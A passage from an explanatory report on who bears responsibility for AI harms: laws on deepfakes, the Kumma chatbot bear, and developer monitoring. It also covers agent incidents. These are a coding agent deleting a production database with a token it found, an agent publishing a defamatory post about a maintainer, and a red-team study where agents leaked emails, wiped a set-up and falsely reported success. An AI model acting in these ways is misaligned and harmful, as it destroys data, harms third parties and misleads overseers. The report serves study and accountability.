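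A separate law makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. It took effect on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

#### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to deployers and to providers, including those outside the EU. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

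A provider can break the ban without intending anyone to make such pictures. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislature's reasons, explains that the ban also covers a system if the pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of banned material.

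For open-weight models, an important qualification in recital 12 is that safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". A developer has fallen short if a user can defeat the safeguards by rewording a request. If someone has to train the model further, the developer can argue that this was a significant modification and that it is not responsible. But a court could consider how little effort the adaptation takes and how many thousands of people have managed it. Under the recital, corrective measures should also take account of how the provider released the system, including open-source releases, so the legislature did not expect a developer to recall copies it can't reach.

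The ban fits hobbyists poorly. Under the AI Act, a system is on the market only if someone supplies it, free or paid, in the course of a commercial activity. A person who uploads one variant for no money may not meet that condition. A file of parameters alone may also be a model or part of one, not a complete AI system. The Act's duties for deployers exempt purely personal use, so a man at home who makes sexual deepfakes of a colleague may be outside the ban, though national criminal law may still apply to him. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

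Hosts come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. On the day the ban began, the European Commission used that law to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. It did not name Hugging Face or Civitai.

#### The US law

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. Because both rules cover images, a woman who finds a model variant named after her can demand that the platform remove explicit sample images, but apparently not the variant itself. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* points out that models designed to make such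 images break Hugging Face's content policy. To have the variant removed, she would have to rely on the company to enforce that policy.

### Filtering the training data

The laws put most of the burden on people who act after release, when the original developer has lost control of the model. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, urges governments to require safety measures before a model is released and independent audits before and after. One such measure is to remove sexual pictures from the training data, which leaves the model less able to produce them.

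Filtering the training data can't keep a person's likeness out of a variant, because the variant's maker supplies it. The private individual on Civitai need never have appeared in the original data. Filtering can, however, keep the model from learning about nudity. When the claims firm's training removed the model's refusals, it only exposed abilities the model already had, whereas undoing a filter requires teaching the model something it never learned.

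Filtering should protect against casual misuse, but Hawkins and colleagues judge that it has limited effect because people can so easily train a model further on their own machines. They did not test this by comparing filtered models with unfiltered ones, so their figures don't show how much extra work a filter creates.

The extra work may matter less than it seems, because people share the results. If restoring the missing knowledge took a skilled person a month, most of the 2,804 uploaders on Civitai would never bother. But if one of them did and posted the result, the others could start from that version, and the filter would no longer add any work for them.

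People can also avoid a filter on image generators by using other software. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) identifies open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that people without technical skills can use. A face-swapping model transfers a face to an existing picture, so it does not need to be able to generate a body.

### Withholding release

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and outputs, and Hawkins and colleagues observe that this often makes these images harder to produce. Their figures also suggest that each new release matters, even though older models are already in circulation. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. In the sample the researchers examined more closely, Flux variants depicting real people had about 720,000 downloads by the end of that year,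 compared with about 760,000 for the Stable Diffusion equivalents, which had been on the site much longer.

If Flux had been withheld, some of the people who downloaded its variants would presumably have used Stable Diffusion instead. Withholding it would probably still have meant fewer or less convincing fakes, since the researchers credit Flux with better images and easier adaptation.

Withholding a model also denies it to people who would not use it to make sexual deepfakes. About 86% of the variants in the closer sample were not designed to depict a real person. People use image models in animation, architecture, teaching and advertising, and open weights let them adapt a model to a style or product that its developer never thought of. Open weights also let them keep confidential pictures on their own machines. And they don't depend on a supplier that could change the underlying model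 at any time, as the company with the CV-ranking tool did.

Withholding a model's weights does not help if the developer fails to use the control it keeps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the Oxford study, and Google's image models are closed. This is relevant when weighing the study's recommendations, but it does not affect the counts.

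### How much care an open-weight developer owes

Neither filtering nor withholding one model would have prevented these deepfakes altogether. Developers of open-weight models could reasonably object to being held responsible for every variant, since they can't supervise the people who make the variants. California's vetoed bill would have required only reasonable care before release, a standard that depends partly on what the developer could have foreseen. When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, its developer could perhaps have argued that nobody knew how many people would adapt it to make sexual deepfakes, but by August 2024 Civitai had been publishing the evidence for almost two years.

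A developer releasing an image model now could be expected to filter its training data, have specialists try to adapt the model for abuse, and delay release if they succeed too easily. Testing whether a model can make child abuse images needs legal protection, because making such an image is normally a crime even for a tester. The EU ban allows for these tests where national law provides a defence.

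Hosts can act more easily and more precisely than developers can. Hugging Face can delete a variant that depicts a named woman without affecting people who use the original model to draw buildings. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts demand evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person, and ban the accounts responsible for many of the uploads. After a ban on one site, some uploaders move to another, as happened in 2025, so every large host would have to apply the rule. It would still miss variants that people exchange in private, where the only remaining precautions are those the developer took before release.

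## A chatbot in a teddy bear: what the developer of a hosted model can see and stop

The developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux could not see what people made with their models or take the models back. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has more control, because every request passes through those servers and the developer can close a customer's account. OpenAI had this control over Kumma, a talking teddy bear that discussed sexual fetishes with its testers. OpenAI suspended the toymaker only after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it.

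### What the testers found

The Singapore company FoloToy sold Kumma, a teddy bear, for 99 dollars. The bear's microphone and speaker connected over the internet to a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the owner could choose another model on a web page. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and two other toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, which released their report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, on 13 November 2025. They had also bought a fourth toy, but it could not hold an internet connection.

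In short conversations, Kumma usually gave a little information about a mature topic and then changed the subject. These limits broke down in the testers' longer conversations, which lasted between ten minutes and an hour. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear described several kinds and asked which sounded most fun. In another conversation, it raised role-play between teachers and students, and between parents and children, without any prompting on those themes. The testers thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, but they warned that a single stray word could lead the bear to escalate.

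Kumma also told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, one of the best-known details of the case, while testers were running it on a model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI would have had no record of that conversation, and suspending FoloToy's OpenAI account would not have prevented it.

The other two toys did better. Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's Grok model), kept to its limits on sex and weapons even in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, retained almost nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation had little chance to escalate. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. This suggests that a toymaker can build a safer toy with the same supplier, although Murray and colleagues could not determine which model the rocket used.

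### Suspension and return

On 14 November, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit. A news agency photograph dated 27 November, carried in The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025), shows a website selling Kumma again.

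It is unclear which model the bear used when it returned. The news agency AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* reported that it would run on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. The news aggregator Particle.news reported that neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed FoloToy's reinstatement. Both accounts of the model could be true, since Kumma's owners could switch between models and a chatbot platform can offer models from several developers.

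PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025 and found it "better behaved", a phrase FoloToy now quotes on its website. In PIRG's next annual tests, in November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two of the other six toys failed much as Kumma had a year earlier. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives, and a plastic bunny from Alilo, sold for children as young as 3, gave sexual advice. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo's bunny had also failed the year before, and the company had promised a rigorous review.

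*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. FoloToy's improvement suggests that a toymaker can fix this fault, but the panda and the bunny suggest that others will keep selling toys with it until somebody tests them.

### How a developer learns what its customers build

A developer can ask new customers what they are building. For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, PIRG tested whether developers do this by signing up for developer access to several companies' models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number, Futurism reported. Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models. The testers built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms,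 taking under 15 minutes on each, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

PIRG also found more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as running on leading models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Some of these claims may be false, because a seller can put ChatGPT's name on a box to attract buyers. A developer that asked its customers what they made could tell which claims were true.

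Usage policies are the conditions a customer accepts to get access to a model. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, but it lets companies build products for younger children if they keep minors safe and do not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI has said that these rules bind every developer who uses its models and that it monitors and enforces them, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). The policies give OpenAI grounds to suspend a customer that breaks them, but OpenAI has to find out about the breach some other way.

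Automated monitoring can provide that information. A classifier scores each request and each answer for signs of forbidden content, such as sexual material or threats. Because a language model keeps no memory between requests, the customer's software normally sends the earlier conversation with each new question. A classifier could therefore examine an hour of escalating talk in one request. OpenAI also offers its customers tools for detecting harmful content themselves, but Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toymakers were required to use them or whether they did.

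A developer can review past conversations through its logs, the stored copies of requests and answers. OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 allowed it to keep business customers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. If a parent complained about Kumma, OpenAI could in principle search the previous month of FoloToy's traffic to see whether other children had heard the same things.

Of these channels, only outside complaints are known to have worked in this case. OpenAI may have flagged FoloToy earlier through its own monitoring, but it announced no action until PIRG published its findings.

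### What hides a customer from view

Requests from a toy can look harmless to the model's developer. A chatbot may be right to answer an adult's question about sexual role-play frankly, but it should refuse if a six-year-old asks the same thing. The text that reaches the developer may not show which of them is asking, particularly if the toy has already transcribed the child's voice. The toymaker's instructions to the model may mention a friendly bear, but so might those of a children's author testing dialogue.

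Searching for toymakers by their traffic would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer has a million customer accounts, 200 of which belong to makers of children's toys. A classifier that recognises 90% of the toymakers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would flag 180 toymakers and about 10,000 other accounts. Staff would have to look at more than 50 accounts for each toymaker they found. Asking customers at sign-up whether they make children's toys would identify the honest toymakers, and a false answer would give the developer a clear reason to suspend the others.

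The contract can also limit what the developer sees. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer promises not to store a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. Businesses with confidential material ask for these agreements, which also suit companies that handle children's data. A classifier can still check each request as it passes through, but the developer cannot search old conversations after a complaint or notice a pattern that builds up over weeks.

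Many customers don't deal with the model's developer. They may rent the model from a cloud company that runs it on its own servers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on its Azure service. Microsoft's terms have kept Azure customers' requests from OpenAI. Or customers may use a platform like Coze, which buys access to models and resells it as part of a kit for building chatbots. In that case, the developer sees a large account in the platform's name, with the toymaker's requests mixed among thousands of others.

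The table sets out what this typically means for a toymaker, though individual contracts differ.

| How the toymaker gets the model | What the model's developer can see | Who can cut the toymaker off |
|---|---|---|
| From the developer, on standard terms | Requests as they arrive, and stored copies for a limited time | The developer |
| From the developer, with zero retention | Requests as they arrive, but no copies afterwards | The developer |
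| From a cloud company that hosts the model | Usually no requests | The cloud company |
| From a chatbot platform | Requests in the platform's name | The platform |

Privacy law also makes it harder to monitor conversations for abuse. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13, and forbids keeping the information longer than reasonably necessary. Storing months of a child's conversations to check them for abuse is hard to reconcile with that limit. The Act covers a service for the general public only if the company actually knows that it is collecting a child's information, which gives developers another reason not to ask whether a user is a child.

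### Who could have assessed the bear

FoloToy knew it was putting a chatbot into a soft toy. It chose the default model, wrote the instructions for the bear's personality, and could have held an hour-long conversation with the finished product before selling it. PIRG's testers found the problems without access to the model's parameters or OpenAI's records. According to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, R.J. Cross, who led the research, said toymakers could easily have spotted many of the problems if they had looked harder.

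OpenAI knew more than FoloToy about the weakness that the testers exposed. In August 2025, three months before PIRG's report, it publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. A toy designed to keep a child talking will run into this problem more often than a program that answers a single question. FoloToy could have read the statement, but OpenAI would have been better placed to understand what it meant for a talking toy, if it had known that it was supplying one.

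Some of the risk came from putting a model made for adults in a child's toy. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews children's media, tested other AI toys and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children. It attributes part of the problem to companies adding child-safety layers to a model trained on adult material. A toymaker can add such a layer but cannot retrain a hosted model from scratch. OpenAI could train a model for young children, but it had decided not to offer its own chatbot to anyone under 13.

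Outsiders still know little about what toymakers test. In December 2025, US senators wrote to AI toy companies to express concern about the toys (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and others then wrote to the companies, including FoloToy, asking them to publish the reports they submitted to the Senate (Fairplay, 2026).

### Whether responsibility belongs with the customer

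OpenAI's policies make the customer responsible for keeping children safe. Similarly, under EU product law, the manufacturer of a finished product is responsible for all of it, including the parts it bought. Much in the Kumma case supports this approach. FoloToy knew who the users were, could test the bear cheaply, and fixed it once it had a reason to. If OpenAI alone had been responsible, FoloToy could have avoided the consequences of its own choices, including the option of running the bear on Mistral's model.

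But FoloToy owed this duty to OpenAI, under a contract that no family was party to. American toy standards cover hazards such as lead and choking, and Cross called AI toys "practically unregulated" after the suspension. That left OpenAI to enforce the rule, and it had not asked its customers what they were making. Its main sanction, suspension, was also weak, because a suspended toymaker can go to another supplier or a platform. Kumma was on sale again within two weeks.

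The toymaker should therefore be responsible for the toy's behaviour, but that is not enough. The model's developer should also have to ask whether a product is for children, warn the customer about known weaknesses such as the one in long conversations, and investigate credible complaints. None of these requires it to supervise every conversation. Cross objected in 2026 that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties" to make their technology safe, a complaint that was partly about the missing questions at sign-up.

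In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. California will pause sales of such toys from 1 January 2027, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) on the blog ToyNews Online. A test before sale would have caught Kumma whichever model it used, but it would be less reliable for a toy whose maker can later replace the model over the internet.

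### What developers publish about use

Parents, regulators and researchers cannot see a developer's logs, so they depend on what it publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, rated 13 developers on how much they disclose, with a maximum score of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, a significant fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which assessed several companies for the first time and added questions about usage data and monitoring.

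The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five developers of open-weight models, as a group, outscored the eight closed developers in every area. Closed developers can usually see far more of how people use their models, so a lack of information does not seem to be the main reason for the gap in disclosure about use and impact. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which release open-weight models, all came in the bottom half, so open weights don't guarantee openness about use.

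Some developers publish studies of how their models are used. OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT use draws on consumer accounts, so it leaves out companies that build products on its models. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index covers requests from business customers as well as consumer conversations, and groups them by type of task. Such studies are useful to economists, but a category such as "education" or "creative writing" would not show how many talking toys it includes. To learn that, the public would need counts by product type and intended user's age, along with the number of accounts suspended and the reasons.

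### The case for more monitoring, and the objections

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 annual report. By November 2026, campaigners had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone. If many of these toys use the same few models, the developers of those models could look for one fault across all of them, which no toymaker or consumer group can do. They could also act quickly. OpenAI was able to suspend FoloToy within days because the company's bear depended on OpenAI's servers. If the bear had run an open-weight model on its own chip, a suspension would not have stopped it.

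The strongest objection is that keeping longer logs to protect children could also put them at risk, because OpenAI would be creating another store of the data that PIRG wants companies to collect less of. Murray and colleagues warn that a child may confide in a toy without realising that a company is listening, and that every extra company holding the data makes a leak more likely. Criminals can use recordings to clone a child's voice and persuade parents that the child has been kidnapped. Stored conversations can also be sought as evidence in unrelated lawsuits. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence.

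Businesses have their own reasons to object to monitoring. A customer's requests can reveal its product plans, its clients' affairs and the instructions that make its product distinctive. The developer may also be working with a competitor. OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, in 2025, and a small toymaker might reasonably not want OpenAI's staff to read the instructions for its characters. If monitoring became too intrusive, such customers could move to open-weight models, where the original developer would not be watching.

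Confidentiality is a much weaker reason for withholding totals, because a developer can publish the number of children's products on its service without naming a customer. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, so having commercial customers does not seem to prevent disclosure.

Developers could also answer much of the privacy objection by checking content as it passes through and keeping only the conversations that a classifier flags. They could apply a stricter standard only to accounts that have declared a children's product, which would remove most of the false alarms. Reviewers would still see some private conversations, and the stricter standard would miss toymakers who lied or bought access through somebody else.

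Developers can also do what PIRG did and buy the toys. One of each of the two dozen or so that PIRG found advertised in March 2026 would cost about 2,400 dollars at Kumma's price, plus the testers' time. Developers could test them regardless of the contract's terms on logs, and nobody would have to read a child's conversation. This works only for products on public sale, so it would not help with software like the home insurer's claims program, which outsiders cannot buy and test.

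## Agents assembled from parts made by different parties

When Kumma gave bad advice, a person still had to act on it. An agent can run commands, send emails and publish text without waiting for anyone, sometimes for days at a time. It also tends to have more suppliers than a toy. One company trains the model, another writes the scaffold, and the agent works through accounts on services that other companies designed for people. Its operator, the person or firm that runs it, supplies the instructions, often in plain English.

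In the first half of 2026, two agents assembled from different parties' components harmed people who had not helped build them. The suppliers were known in one case, but in the other nobody knew who was running the agent.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held the live data those firms use. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) gives the date as 24 April. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on the servers of Railway, a cloud host.

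The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Railway stored with the volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

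This happened on a Friday. On Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with what he calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken and saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation so far, and it can be plausible without being true. It is more useful as evidence of what the agent had been told. It quotes a rule against destructive commands, and Crane says the rules it mentions match Cursor's documented instructions and his own.

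### What each party relied on

Railway confirmed most of this. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the token gave access to the whole account. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that other software uses, took effect immediately.

The two accounts differ on whether Crane could have made a safer token. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to one environment within one project, but concedes that the broadest was the easiest to create. Crane is still partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where software can act but not what it can do there, and a token for managing web addresses needs both limits. Railway describes limits on actions only for third-party apps that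 log in on a customer's behalf.

The data was recoverable. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the database within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used an old part of the API. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time Railway restored the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

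| Party | Its safeguards | What it relied on | What it said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the customer | Written rules for the agent, and Railway's backups | A token made for web addresses could do nothing else, and the backups would survive if the original did not | Cursor and Railway had failed, and it had set up the agent as vendors recommend |
| Cursor, the scaffold | Instructions against destructive commands, and features meant to block them or ask for approval | The model would follow its instructions | No statement reported |
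| Anthropic, the model | The model's training | The scaffold and the customer would limit what the model could reach | No statement reported |
| Railway, the host | Delayed deletion on its website, narrower tokens and off-site copies | Whoever sent a valid request meant it | It had closed the gap in its API and would make the choice of token clearer |

The account here of what Cursor and Anthropic relied on is inferred from how their products work. The chain of suppliers was confusing even to reporters, and Leib's article wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

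### Who could have prevented the deletion most cheaply

Some social media users blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He may not have intended to give it access, but an agent that can read a company's files can also read any password in them. PocketOS could also have kept a recent copy of its database with another company, which would have protected it against human mistakes as well.

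But Railway probably had the easiest precaution to take. It already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, so it had evidently foreseen accidental ones. Within days of the incident it extended the delay to the API, which protected all its customers at once. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts and other automated jobs had used the API, and that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it. The agent's request looked the same as one from a script, but no person had intended it.

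Cursor and Anthropic are harder to judge. A written rule makes a model less likely to take an action but can't prevent it. Crane therefore wants the systems that carry out commands to enforce the limits, for example by requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Cursor could have enforced such limits because its software passes on the model's commands, and its documentation described guardrails that could stop destructive ones. Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent. If that account is accurate, the company knew that its restrictions could fail.

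Anthropic could in principle have used a classifier on the model's output to flag a command to delete a volume, but programmers routinely delete volumes for good reasons, and it may not be clear from the command whether the data are live. A human reviewer could not have stepped in within nine seconds. Of the four parties, Anthropic knew least about what the command would destroy. Crane treated the incident as a failure by Cursor, by Railway and in the design of the backups, and wrote that he would address the model developer's responsibility separately.

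The rental firms had chosen only PocketOS among these suppliers. If the data had been permanently lost, they would have sought compensation first from PocketOS, which would then have had to recover what it could from companies whose standard terms it had accepted.

### An attack from an unknown operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. He helps decide which of other people's changes to accept. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that coding agents had flooded projects like his with poor contributions, so matplotlib required a human to show that they understood any new code.

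In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a minor performance improvement. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed it. The account belonged to an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, which replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that criticised Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice.

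Shambaugh could see that he was dealing with an agent, but not who ran it. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's instructions on his blog, The Shamblog, in the series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

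### Who wrote the agent's instructions

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source scaffold that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which it gives to the model on every run. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back against people who tried to intimidate it and champion free speech. It also contained instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information. It had no instruction to attack anyone, and The Shamblog notes that it contains none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get round a model's safety training.

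At least three parties may have written parts of this file. OpenClaw's developers supplied the template, in which they invite the agent to edit the file as it learns. The operator seems to have added some lines, judging by the spelling mistakes. The agent may have written the lines about standing firm and free speech, since the operator claimed not to know when they had appeared.

The operator said that they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went out. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that this is broadly true, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. The best evidence for the operator's claim is the timing. The Shamblog used GitHub's public records to show that the agent's account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The agent's posts also followed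 one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. However, the operator is anonymous, had a motive to play down their role and released no activity logs.

Even in the version of events most favourable to the operator, they made choices that bear on their responsibility. They had the agent schedule its own reminders to look for projects, propose changes and answer comments, and told it to blog frequently. When it reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it told them about the angry reactions to its post, they told it to act more professionally, and they kept it running for six days after the attack. An operator who lets an agent post publicly, tells it not to ask before replying and doesn't read what it publishes takes a foreseeable risk with other people's reputations.

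The companies that trained the models are harder to hold responsible, because nobody outside knows which ones they were. The operator switched between several models from different providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. OpenClaw's developers saw none of it, because the software ran on a virtual machine the operator controlled. But they chose to let agents rewrite their own instructions by default.

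According to a later comment from the agent's account, the operator should not be held responsible because the guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the attack. That timing counts against the operator. California law already bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but a victim must identify a defendant before the rule can help.

### What Shambaugh could do

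Shambaugh's main remedy was to publish his side of the story. He spent hours drafting a reply on the day of the attack, and he thinks it worked because he already understood these agents and had been careful about what strangers could find out about him. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

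A few days later, the technology site Ars Technica covered the attack, but its reporter had used AI, and the article attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. Ars Technica admitted the error and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh knew who had wronged him, and so did the more than 1,300 readers who commented on the site's statement. The operator of MJ Rathbun, by contrast, offered what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology and faced no consequences for it, because nobody knew their name.

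Anyone suing for defamation would first have had to ask a court to order GitHub or an internet provider to identify the account's owner. That is slow and expensive, and may lead only to a throwaway email address. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

### Two weeks of trying to break OpenClaw agents

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents in a laboratory and invited 20 AI researchers to misuse them for two weeks, which was closer to a controlled test than either incident. The agents had their own virtual machines, email accounts and long-term memory, and used the chat service Discord to talk to their owners, one another and strangers. They could run any command on their machines and change their own instruction files. Four of the six agents on the two Discord servers used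 Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the other two used Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved at PocketOS.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting the whole email account, asked her to confirm, and then wiped its email set-up. Nobody had consulted the owner, who had to reinstall the set-up by hand.

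Ash erased only the software and settings on its own machine, which is less damage than the paper suggests when it describes an agent destroying its own mail server. The secret email was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, though Ash had reported it gone. Ash had therefore disabled something its owner needed without achieving what the stranger wanted.

The researchers documented eleven such cases. Some agents gave strangers other people's emails, including 124 records in one exchange. One agent refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed the same number when asked for the messages that contained it. In other cases, the agents refused to help forge an email or tamper with stored messages, and one warned another that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt at manipulation.

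The study looked for single examples, so it shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often. It also tested an early version of OpenClaw whose scheduling features often broke down, and some of the faults may disappear with better engineering. Others may be harder to remove, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text and has no reliable way to tell which has authority.

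The laboratory's agents rarely pursued long projects on their own. Even when told to work independently, they usually came back to their owners for detailed instructions, and people had to write specific instructions to keep them active. If MJ Rathbun was similar, its 59 hours of unsupervised work was due in good part to the schedule its operator had told it to set up.

Shapira and colleagues use the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and do not claim that an agent can bear it. They point out that a model's provider shapes its behaviour through training, while the owner shapes it through instructions and permissions. Shapira and colleagues say they have no answer to who is responsible when those influences conflict, as when an agent must choose between obeying its owner and keeping someone else's secret. They also leave open whether a leak of private emails is the fault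 of the person who asked for them or of whoever built an agent without adequate safeguards.

The question of who was responsible for the wiped email account has a partial answer. The researcher who asked for the reset knew that the account belonged to somebody else. The owner had given the agent unrestricted powers and had not set a rule, enforced outside the model, that only the owner could approve irreversible actions. OpenClaw's developers could have built in such a rule for everyone. Kimi's developer had trained a model that gave in to persistent requests, but did not control which commands the model could run or whose account it would use.

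### Many agents, few models, few published tests

The last party's position matters because so many agents run on the same few models. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents that researchers from several universities released in February 2026, found that almost all depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A model that tends to give in to strangers may therefore cause trouble in many products.

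The companies selling the agents publish little about their own tests. According to the index, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety testing, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. These figures measure disclosure, and a company might test its product thoroughly but keep the results private, though a customer in Crane's position can't rely on unpublished results.

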